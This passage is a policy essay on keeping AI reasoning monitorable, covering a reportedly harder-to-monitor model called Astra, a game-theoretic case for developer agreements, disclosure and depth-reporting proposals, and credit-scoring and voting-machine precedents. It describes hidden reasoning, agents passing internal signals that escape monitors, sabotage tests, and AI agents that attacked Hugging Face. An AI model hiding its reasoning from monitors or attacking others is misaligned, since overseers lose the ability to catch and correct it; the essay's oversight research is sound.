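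Greenblatt's side worries more about future models. Several researchers, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, feared that OpenAI had started a race towards more and more recurrence. To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to add layers, which makes the model bigger and training more expensive. With a looped model, the developer can increase the number of passes instead. Depth in ordinary models has grown so slowly that, Sheffield and colleagues estimate, even doubling it through loops would equal years of normal growth. Some critics also wanted a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance, and they considered even a small step a violation.

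Pachocki seems to share part of this fear. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored, and he told journalists he expected models' reasoning to become steadily harder to monitor. Three days after Astra's release, he published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

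Both readings can be true, because the reassuring one concerns Astra alone and the fear of a race concerns the whole industry. Astra's reported depth is modest, and by itself it looks like a limited retreat. But OpenAI chose the limit, outsiders cannot check it, and in September no rival was obliged to stop at the same point. Depth is also rising elsewhere. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has considerably more depth per layer than standard transformers because it uses a different mechanism for carrying information along the text, and Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. The fear of a race seems better founded, since it requires only that companies keep responding to their existing incentives.

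### What rewarded the choice and what penalised it

Customers paid for Astra because it performed well. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called it probably the best model he had used. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead on an independent index of coding tasks was much smaller. No outsider can tell how much of the improvement came from recurrent depth, if OpenAI used it, but customers had no reason to care.

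The visible penalty was bad publicity, which had some effect. Within days, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a figure for the depth of its models, though outsiders could not check it. He also said that OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organisations, and some of the critics later drafted proposals for companies to disclose their models' depth. Europe already has a code of practice under which companies file reports on monitorability with regulators.

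OpenAI may also have weakened its own safety cases. It describes monitorability as a core pillar of them, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning leaves the company with less evidence that its systems are safe. That loss would matter more if a regulator or an insurer had to accept the safety case before release.

In terms of the break-even condition, keeping the ordinary design would have meant accepting lower performance or paying for a larger model, and the benefit would have been little more than avoiding a week of bad press. Even that benefit was uncertain. OpenAI's system card disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, but the public learned the suspected reason only because someone with inside knowledge talked to a reporter. If OpenAI is right that Astra's shorter reasoning was unintentional, a reward for choosing legible designs might not have changed anything, because nobody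 at the company thought they were choosing an illegible one.

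## Proposals for an agreement to keep AI reasoning readable

Customers and critics did not give OpenAI enough reason to keep Astra's reasoning readable, but an agreement with its rivals might have. Since 2025, researchers and an industry body have proposed several such agreements, from loosely worded norms to an international treaty.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. As in the earlier invented example, doing so costs $40 million a year, and a company that does it alone also loses $20 million in sales, here to its rival. Each company gains $30 million a year for every developer whose models are readable, itself included, because readable models make accidents that would hurt the whole industry less likely and because both companies learn from what the monitors catch. No government rewards readability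 yet. The table shows each company's net gain or loss in millions of dollars a year.

| | B keeps reasoning readable | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps reasoning readable** | A 20, B 20 | A −30, B 50 |
| **A drops it** | A 50, B −30 | A 0, B 0 |

Both companies would rather have 20 than nothing. But if B keeps its reasoning readable, A can raise its result from 20 to 50 by dropping readable reasoning. If B drops it, A avoids a loss of 30 by dropping it too. A therefore does better by dropping it whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop it and end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

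The dilemma exists only for a middle range of costs:

| Extra cost | Both keep | Keeps while rival drops | Drops while rival keeps | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 5 | 50 | Both keep, with no agreement |
| 40 | 20 | −30 | 50 | Both keep only if an agreement holds |
| 70 | −10 | −60 | 50 | Neither wants an agreement |

If *b* is what each readable model is worth to each developer, *s* the sales that a lone complier loses and *c* the extra cost, an agreement is useful when:

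*b − s < c < 2b*

With these numbers, that means a cost between $10 million and $60 million per model. Above $60 million, the developers would reject the agreement even if they trusted each other completely. Society might still want the readable models. At $70 million each, two would cost $140 million, and if each spares outsiders $90 million of harm, as in the earlier example, they would prevent $180 million of harm in total. But getting them built would take a law or a subsidy.

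Real developers play this game again with every release, so they can punish cheating if they notice it. At a cost of 40, a company that secretly drops readable reasoning gains an extra 30 a year until its rival finds out and does the same. After that, it forgoes the 20 a year that the agreement was worth. If the rival finds out after six months, the company has gained 15 and loses it over the next nine months. If the rival takes three years, the company gains 90 and takes four and a half years to lose it. An agreement therefore depends heavily on how quickly each party can see what the others are building.

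### Norms that give way to cost

The weakest proposal comes from the AI industry. In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended four norms. Developers should publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. "All else equal", they should also avoid training chains of thought to look nice and, until interpretability methods offer similar insight, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of these recommendations.

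In the game above, all else is not equal, because the readable design requires a sacrifice. A norm that developers can set aside to avoid that sacrifice doesn't change any of the numbers in the table. The Forum does give one example involving a sacrifice, in which a developer might turn down a change that would make its model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. It doesn't say what a developer should do if the gain in capability is large, which is the case that matters most for competition.

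### Disclosure of monitorability

Publishing results would at least let developers see what their rivals are doing. In July 2026, Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest presented *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference. They asked developers to let qualified outsiders read raw chains of thought and to report four indicators:

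- Naturalness is how easily people can read the text.
- Faithfulness is how well the text matches the computation behind the answer.
- Detection is the share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system catches or misses.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions.

In a November update with the same title, Davies and Bearman (2026) added that outsiders should also be able to check relevant details of the architecture. A model can keep writing a chain of thought after it no longer needs one, so the text alone could be falsely reassuring.

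Both versions include an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the first audit, no company had reported every indicator, but every indicator had been reported by at least one company. By mid-October, all three had full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark typically means that a company tested only one area, published the result in a research paper rather than a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman conclude that full reporting is feasible, which seems a little generous because uplift is the only indicator that any of the companies reports fully.

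The companies also define their terms differently and mostly run private tests, so readers can't tell from the reports whose model is easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman regret this, but they decline to prescribe particular tests, partly because developers could tune their models to a fixed test. Their choice makes sense for following one company over time, but it is awkward for an agreement, where each party needs to know whether the others are complying.

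Access for outsiders would help, but developers have reasons to guard raw chains of thought. Rivals could train models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman still point to precedents for sharing. Several developers shared raw chains of thought with METR in a pilot risk assessment, and Anthropic has said it would generally seek to give outside evaluators architectural information that is highly relevant to risk, though it warned about leaks.

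Disclosure restricts what developers report but not what they build. Davies and Bearman hope it will make a decline in monitorability embarrassing and reassure each company that the others are making the same sacrifice. But they acknowledge that such pressure did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra.

### Verified reports of depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, proposes that each developer report the opaque serial depth of its models so that companies can compare them. An outside evaluator would verify the figures. A company could state depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth, using the same method to measure both. Outsiders could measure the open model themselves, which they can't do with GPT-4, the baseline Pachocki used for Astra.

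The evaluator wouldn't have to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees could be enough if employees also had a way to tell the evaluator that the company is lying. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but the evidence could be weak if only a few people know the full design and all of them own shares in the company.

The reports would cover all general-purpose models inside a company, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood notes that a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor architecture more easily early in research, and that public understanding would otherwise lag behind what the companies are developing.

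Redwood acknowledges that depth does not fully capture hidden communication between AI agents. Agents can pass internal signals to each other instead of written messages, and some ways of doing this would hide a lot of communication while adding little depth. Companies should therefore also describe in general terms how their agents communicate. They should share their evidence on monitorability too, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments.

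Finally, Redwood asks companies to publish a policy on trade-offs. Each would explain which architectures it thinks could allow much more hidden reasoning and roughly how much of its research effort goes into them. It would also state what evidence would persuade it that such an architecture is harmless, and how much performance it would give up to avoid those without that evidence. A company could comply by announcing that performance always comes first, but its rivals would then know its position within months. In the invented game, a six-month reporting cycle would limit a cheat's gain to about 15.

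### Matching the measure to the cost

Disclosure cannot help much if developers must give up so much to keep reasoning readable that honest ones want to stop. In their September 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues propose different forms of coordination depending on how much developers must give up. They call this burden the "monitorability tax", using the term more broadly than OpenAI does, and weigh it against the benefit to society.

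If keeping AI reasoning readable is a fairly small burden, companies could agree among themselves to do it. If the burden is larger, a government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought, or refuse to buy models that lack one. A government that feared losing AI development to other countries might need an international agreement. Delaney considers such an agreement difficult but possible if the United States and China both decide that monitoring matters for safety.

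The two-player game supports this ordering. A voluntary agreement can work in the middle range, but above it, only a law or a payment will work. A national law also stops domestic rivals, but not foreign ones, from taking a complying company's customers.

Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures that could serve all three kinds of coordination. They advise governments to set up verification now, before any rule exists, and they ask outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case the current ones disappear. Both recommendations make sense however large the cost turns out to be.

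The future size of this efficiency penalty is very uncertain. Oscar Delaney asked an informal sample of technical safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would make models by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied widely. He suspects that coordination would fail if the penalty exceeded about three times. If effective computing power triples every year, the earlier formula for delay puts readable models one year behind with a threefold penalty and about two years behind with a tenfold penalty.

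Delaney also doubts whether a temporary success would be a good thing. If developers avoided hidden reasoning for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, they would have far more computing power and could use it on the newly permitted architectures all at once. AI capabilities might jump suddenly, just as overseers lost their best view of what models were doing. But those years would also give researchers models they understood better, which they could study and use for sensitive safety work. Delaney was undecided when the report came out. He still leaned towards preserving readable reasoning, but thought the case for it was less clear than when the project began.

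The agreement's design partly determines how dangerous its collapse would be. If a flat ban failed, the whole advantage of hidden reasoning would become available at once. A limit on depth that rose in small, announced steps would allow some of that advantage gradually, and overseers could check each step before the next. However, it would give up some legibility even if the agreement never collapsed.

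### Binding the outcome or the architecture

In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started a dispute over what developers should promise. He proposed an outcome standard, under which developers would use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to help it succeed. The monitor could read the chain of thought, examine the model's internal signals or use any other technique the company uses in practice. His critics also wanted a design standard, a promise not to train models that reason at length in hidden signals.

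Hubinger's version leaves more room for innovation. Some researchers think that training a model's reasoning directly could make it easier to oversee, and others expect interpretability methods to make hidden reasoning readable. Either group can show that its approach works by having a model pass the test. A company whose model fails can build a better monitor or undo whatever made the model hard to follow. The promise also covers causes of hard-to-follow reasoning that an architecture rule would miss, such as better pretraining.

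The critics worry that an outcome test would come too late, because it can only be run after training. By then, staff would have worked on the project for months, and the company would have strong commercial reasons to use the model. Whether the model had failed would depend on debatable choices, such as how much help the testers should give it. People inside the company would argue about this for every new model, and the critics expect them to lean towards approval. Changing the architecture would mean training the model again. If training cost $100 million, as for the hypothetical developer in an earlier section, a company that followed an architecture rule from the start would give up only the better model it might have had. A company whose model failed the outcome test would also have to write off the $100 million or, more probably, would try to fix the model with some extra training.

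Either kind of promise could be gamed, through the definition of depth in one case and the choice of tests in the other. The critics add that tests cover only the misbehaviour someone thought to look for, while a chain of thought also exposes problems nobody expected. A model might pass every test even after overseers had lost the ability to spot those unexpected problems.

Hubinger replied that a new design is easier to remove from the next training run once there is concrete evidence that it does harm. Without that evidence, few people will agree to give up something that works. The critics doubted that the evidence would arrive in time, because an architecture might make little difference at first but change how quickly hidden reasoning improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do six minutes' worth of a student's reasoning without writing it down, and that with each generation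 this amount grows by 50% in an ordinary model and doubles in a looped one. After one generation the figures are 9 and 12 minutes, a difference that a company could easily dismiss. After three they are about 20 and 48, and by then the company has built its products, software and research around the looped design.

Some critics would have developers both promise to avoid hidden-reasoning architectures and publish their monitorability results, with a third party vouching for the methods. Developers have less incentive to manipulate tests when they only have to publish the results than when they have to reach a passing score. A publication requirement can also cover tests that are too unreliable to base a decision on alone.

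Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan take a related position in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, developers would preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation, and anyone who departed from chain of thought would have to show that monitorability had not suffered. A company with unclear results would therefore have to keep the old design, whereas under Hubinger's version it will be tempted to go ahead.

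For now, that seems the stronger form, provided that companies decide the question using prototypes, before the expensive training run. It still needs an outcome test alongside it, because it doesn't address ordinary models that gradually become harder to monitor. Someone also has to run the monitoring, whatever developers promise about their models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time.

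### What developers have signed

No developer appears to have signed a commitment specifically to keep reasoning readable. Hubinger, Shah and Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper with Korbak and others, but it is non-binding.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader, voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those auditors could in principle verify the kind of depth reports Redwood wants, if the new standards called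 for them.

In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes as ten principles for responsible, human-centred development. A more specific agreement might be made through a planned standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. Such a body could set a common method for counting depth and discipline members who misreported it.

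### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law may be an obstacle, though it's uncertain how serious. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to use a cheaper or more capable design could look like one. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, which the society said protected public safety. But courts tend to judge industry standards case by case, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

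The antitrust risk probably depends on the form of the agreement. Having each company report its depth through an independent evaluator looks safer than a joint ban on hidden recurrence, because each company could still choose its own architecture. Hubinger suggested that companies might begin with a joint statement asking the government to act, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together. A law requiring readable reasoning would largely remove the risk, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

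## Credit scoring in the United States and the duty to give reasons

AI developers have no binding agreement to keep their models readable, but for decades a US law has given lenders a commercial motive to choose models they can read. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress strengthened two years later, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to explain why. The lender can use any kind of model, but it will struggle to state its reasons if it can't tell how the model arrived at a score.

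### What a lender owes a rejected applicant

Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and can't simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, interprets these duties in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this commentary, the lender must give the principal reasons, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see why a factor such as the age of a car would matter.

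The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may cite "length of residence" in a letter without adding that the applicant has lived there too briefly. The lender also need not use a particular technique. McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, quotes the Federal Reserve's statement that Regulation B "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis". The duty is therefore an outcome standard, which requires accurate reasons but lets the lender choose how to build the model.

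### Reading reasons off a scorecard

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 150 points, and an applicant scores 115.

| Factor | Maximum | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Below maximum | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
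| Age of oldest account | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Late payments | 80 | 50 | 58 | 30 | 8 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 25 | 28 | 15 | 3 |
| **Total** | **250** | **115** | **156** | **135** | **41** |

One common method ranks the factors by how far the applicant falls below the maximum on each, which puts the age of her oldest account first. The CFPB's commentary describes comparing an applicant's result on each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Compared with applicants who just passed, she loses the most points on card use. Both lists are accurate, so even a completely readable model has no single correct set of reasons. The choice of method matters to her because she could gain up to 40 points by paying off her cards, enough for approval, but she can't make her oldest account age any faster.

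This subtraction works because a scorecard is additive, so the points an applicant loses on one factor don't depend on the others. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) contrasts traditional scorecards, in which a given change affects everyone's score by the same amount, with flexible models, in which the amount can differ from person to person. A lender using a flexible model has to work out each applicant's reasons separately.

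A good scorecard is also monotonic, meaning that a better input never lowers the score. Without this property, acting on a stated reason can lower an applicant's score. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network for subprime car loans that raised people's scores as their overdue debt grew. An applicant who lost points for owing too little could receive "total amount past due" as a reason, pay off the debt and end up with a lower score.

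### From scorecards to constrained models

Lenders were using scorecards before the act, partly because a clerk could add up the points by hand. The act gave them a reason to keep scorecards when more complex methods became available. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability, was long the industry standard, according to Equifax's *Putting Neural Network Models to the Test*. A lender can easily convert the regression's weights into points.

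Blattner and Spiess (2023) report in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that limited much of its value, because they were unsure they could comply with the rules. Some developers in effect start with the transparency they need and design the model around it, because they have to show that every relationship in the model has an intuitive and defensible connection with the risk of default.

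Lenders can now use more powerful models while keeping some of the scorecard's advantages. A boosted-tree model adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A monotonic constraint makes the training software reject any split that would give an applicant a lower score for a better input. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) notes that free software such as XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, offers the constraint. The model is still not additive, so heavy card use may lower one applicant's score much more than another's, but it can never raise anyone's score.

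Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, applied the same idea to neural networks in a patented product called NeuroDecision. An input to a neural network affects the score along many paths. For example, one path might have connection weights of 2 and 3, whose product of +6 raises the score, while another has weights of 1 and −4, whose product of −4 lowers it. Because the neurons along these paths respond unevenly, the stronger path for one applicant may be the weaker one for another. As Miller explains, NeuroDecision removes the paths that push the score in the wrong direction, so each input can move the score in only one direction. The lender can then calculate points below the maximum from the network itself.

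The constraint seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. McBurnett and colleagues, who work for Equifax, compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained XGBoost model on 45,000 customers of a European lender. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a model that ranks borrowers no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. NeuroDecision scored 0.421 with 30 variables, and XGBoost scored 0.424 with 80. The XGBoost model also gave some customers higher scores for taking on larger repayments relative to their income.

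McBurnett and colleagues report that every unconstrained network they have compared with NeuroDecision fell behind it within months of deployment. They think the unconstrained networks learned accidental patterns in old data. Equifax has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their explanation is plausible because a constraint that reflects something true about borrowers can stop a model from learning noise.

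Equifax also worked to win acceptance for the design. Its *Summer of AI* reports that the company's data scientists met many times with the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and other agencies to discuss explainable AI. Equifax could hope to recover the expense of this work because lenders needed reasons for their letters and would pay for a model that supplied those reasons. In terms of the break-even condition, the lenders' legal duty created a price premium for the company that built the model.

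### What the FICO challenge measured

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, invited researchers to build an explainable model of credit risk. It supplied about 10,000 real applications for home equity lines of credit, with 23 facts about each applicant. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half did.

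A team from Duke University and elsewhere, including Rudin, entered a model that anyone can read from start to finish. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. The model estimates the risk of default from each group, then combines the ten estimates in a weighted sum.

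The team made the model monotonic by building each factor's points out of steps. One factor is an outside risk rating, and a higher rating means a safer borrower. Everyone with a rating starts at −1.094 risk points. The model adds 0.768 if the rating is below 81, 0.595 if it is below 76, 0.748 if it is below 71 and 0.782 if it is below 64. An applicant rated 72 gets the first two additions, for a total of 0.269, and one rated 60 gets all four, for 1.799. No addition can be negative, so a worse rating can never reduce the estimated risk.

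Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) evaluated the model more fully in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They divided the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They also reported the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
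|---|---|---|
| Duke team's readable model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Rule-learning method used by IBM | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The differences among the first three are too small to matter. The opaque models in the table used the same stepped inputs as the readable one, and XGBoost scored only 70.9% on the original data. Preparing the data carefully therefore made more difference than choosing between a readable model and an opaque one.

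IBM won first place with an even simpler model, which *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes as two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the most accurate model. The judges gave data scientists the explanations and asked them to work out the model's predictions, a test that favours short rules. But the low AUC in the table suggests that the two rules, though they sort applicants into good and bad risks fairly well, barely rank the people within each group. A lender needs a ranking to set interest rates or move its pass mark.

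The challenge supports Rudin's view that readable models can match opaque ones on structured data, but the conditions were favourable because FICO had already turned raw credit records into 23 meaningful facts. The Duke team acknowledged in 2018 that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Opaque models had a bigger advantage in a larger study. Blattner and Spiess, then at Stanford, worked with the nonprofit research group FinRegLab on records of more than 600,000 credit card applicants. They trained a logistic regression on 44 facts about each applicant and an XGBoost model on 652. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871, so the simple model ranked about 82 of every 100 pairs correctly and the complex one about 87.

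That gap isn't due to legibility alone, because the simple model also had much less information. Technology companies built six more models from the same data, including an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints. The study doesn't identify which result belongs to which model, but the six ranged from 0.844 to 0.871. The constrained model therefore trailed the best one by at most 0.027, and perhaps by almost nothing.

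The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a lender could keep an opaque model and extract the reasons for its decisions with a separate tool. They took 3,000 applicants whom a model would reject and used each tool to identify the four facts that had counted most against each person. The two main families of tools were SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each input moved the applicant's score away from a reference score. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to the applicant's.

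Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. In one test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected person on the four named facts. If the model would accept that applicant, something else must have mattered. In another test, they improved the four facts and checked whether the model's decision changed. They also compared the reasons that different tools gave for the same rejection.

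| Result (average) | Best type of SHAP tool | LIME tools | Four random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes accepted, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Lookalikes accepted, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Rejections reversed, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons shared by two tools, complex models | 1.8 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 | – |
| Reasons shared by two tools, logistic regression | 2.4 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 | – |

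For complex models, LIME's reasons were only slightly better than random ones. The best SHAP tools did well on the lookalike test, so a lender that chooses its tool carefully can probably find factors that contributed to a refusal. But two good tools typically agreed on fewer than half of an applicant's four reasons. Much of the disagreement came from near-duplicate facts, such as payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late, and it shrank when the researchers grouped similar facts.

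The researchers could not test how well lenders turn technical factors into a letter that applicants understand, because the data provider had hidden the names of some facts. They expect more information to be lost at that stage when a lender has to reduce hundreds of inputs to four reasons.

McBurnett and colleagues also tested a cruder substitute, a logistic regression trained to stand in for a NeuroDecision network, and it did much worse. Its reasons differed from the network's in content or order for 95% of consumers. One consumer had lost the most points in the network because of debts sent to collectors, but the regression listed her card use, which was not among the network's top four reasons. The 95% figure overstates the problem because it counts every change of order, but someone who followed the regression's reasons could have paid down her cards for little benefit.

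### Pressure from bank supervisors

Banks had a further reason to avoid models they couldn't explain. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The agencies called for "effective challenge", meaning critical examination of a model by qualified people who had not built it. They also called for checks of the model's predictions against what later happened. Insurers and online lenders copied the approach because it was the most concrete guidance available, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance consultancy's site. A reviewer can question a scorecard line by line, but a bank with an opaque model needs extra tests and tools to satisfy the same reviewer. The guidance therefore raised the cost of compliance for banks that used opaque models, though it did not ban them.

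On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements (FindKnowDo, *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*). The FDIC expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Blattner and Spiess had cited the 1997 guidance for the expectation that every relationship in a model be intuitive and defensible.

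The new guidance still covers ordinary machine learning models, including those that score borrowers. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. It therefore leaves out a bank's language models, which are much harder to inspect than its scorecards.

The CFPB had already withdrawn guidance on the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit. Under its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender could not excuse missing reasons by claiming that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also reminded lenders in a footnote to check the accuracy of any tool that approximated a model in order to explain it. A 2023 circular covered lenders' use of the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. The CFPB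 withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the 2023 one in the same withdrawal.

The act and Regulation B remain in force despite the withdrawal of the circulars. Lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, and the official commentary still ties those reasons to the factors actually scored. But the withdrawal removed the clearest official warning that using an opaque model does not excuse lenders from this duty, and lenders may reasonably expect less scrutiny of the tools they use to write their letters to applicants.

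### Legible models or legible letters

The law probably influenced design, at least for a while. Equifax built NeuroDecision around the need to give reasons, and lenders held back from machine learning partly because they doubted they could explain it. However, monotonic constraints make a model only partly legible. People can be sure which way each input moves the score, but they can't read a constrained model made of hundreds of trees the way they can read a scorecard.

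Opaque models have spread despite the duty to give reasons. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning as common in American lending decisions. As explanation tools improved, lenders could produce letters giving reasons without using a readable model, which weakened the legal incentive to use one. Regulation B also lets lenders leave out how and why a factor counted, which makes these letters even easier to produce.

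Applicants never gained access to the credit-scoring models, which remain proprietary. Chen and colleagues describe how the resulting explanations can conflict. The same person might be praised for using little credit and warned about having fewer than five open accounts, with no way to tell whether opening another would help. In their 2018 entry, the Duke team doubted that FICO would want to release a fully readable model even if one existed, and thought companies had little incentive to offer more than an explanation of each decision.

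Regulators could have encouraged legible models with a stricter rule. Equifax's own policy already requires the model that produces a score to produce the reasons for it too. Under such a rule, a lender could not have used a stand-in model to generate the reasons in its letters. But it could still have applied SHAP to an opaque model, so the rule would also have needed a condition such as monotonicity to protect legible design.

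### What a general-purpose model lacks

A duty to explain was unusually easy to impose on credit scoring. The data are in a table with named columns, so a name such as "late payments" can be copied from the model into a letter to the applicant. For most columns, experts also know in advance whether a higher value should raise or lower the score, and they need this knowledge to impose a monotonic constraint. Nobody can specify in the same way whether a given word in a language model's input should make its answer better or worse.

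A lender also makes a defined decision to approve or refuse, and it can compare a rejected applicant with people who narrowly passed. An AI agent that spends a day repairing software makes thousands of small choices, most of which have no pass mark and no obvious comparison. Requiring four principal reasons for each would create a great deal of paperwork, so legislators would have to choose which actions require reasons, such as deleting records or moving money.

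Finally, a rejected credit applicant knows they were refused, has a legal right to the reasons, and has a motive to complain if the reasons look wrong. By contrast, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had not applied to OpenAI for anything and was not owed a notice. People harmed by a general-purpose model may not know that a model was involved, so a duty that relies on them to enforce it will often fail.

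Some uses of a general-purpose model fit the credit-scoring precedent. If a lender let a language model decide who gets a loan, it would still have to give reasons to any applicant it rejected. The model could write the letter itself, but Regulation B requires the factors actually considered, and a model's written reasoning may leave some of them out. The lender might pay extra for a model whose reasoning it could check. More likely, it would use the language model to turn bank statements and payslips into named columns, then let a scorecard make the decision. That would give the applicant usable reasons but give AI developers hardly any incentive to make their models legible.

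## Voting machines and the return to paper

Credit law let lenders keep an opaque model if they could give reasons for its decisions. American election officials went further and replaced their opaque machines. In the early 2000s, many of them had bought voting machines whose results nobody could check. Over the next two decades, states replaced nearly all of these with systems that leave a paper record. Federal money helped pay for both the original machines and their replacements.

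### Federal money for machines nobody could check

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002, after faulty punch-card ballots helped throw the 2000 presidential election into dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Help America Vote Act and Election Administration* (2016) reports that Congress then appropriated $3.28 billion for states to replace voting systems and meet the act's other requirements. States that took the replacement money had to retire all their punch-card and lever machines. The first deadline was the 2004 elections, though extensions eventually ran to 2010, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Help America Vote Act*.

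The act also required every polling place to have at least one machine that voters with disabilities could use, and it named direct-recording electronic machines as one way to comply. These machines typically have a touchscreen and store votes in computer memory. A county facing a deadline could meet both requirements by buying them.

The act required a paper record, but voters didn't have to see it. A machine could comply by printing its stored votes after the polls closed. Such a printout had much the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation, because it would repeat any error already in the machine's memory.

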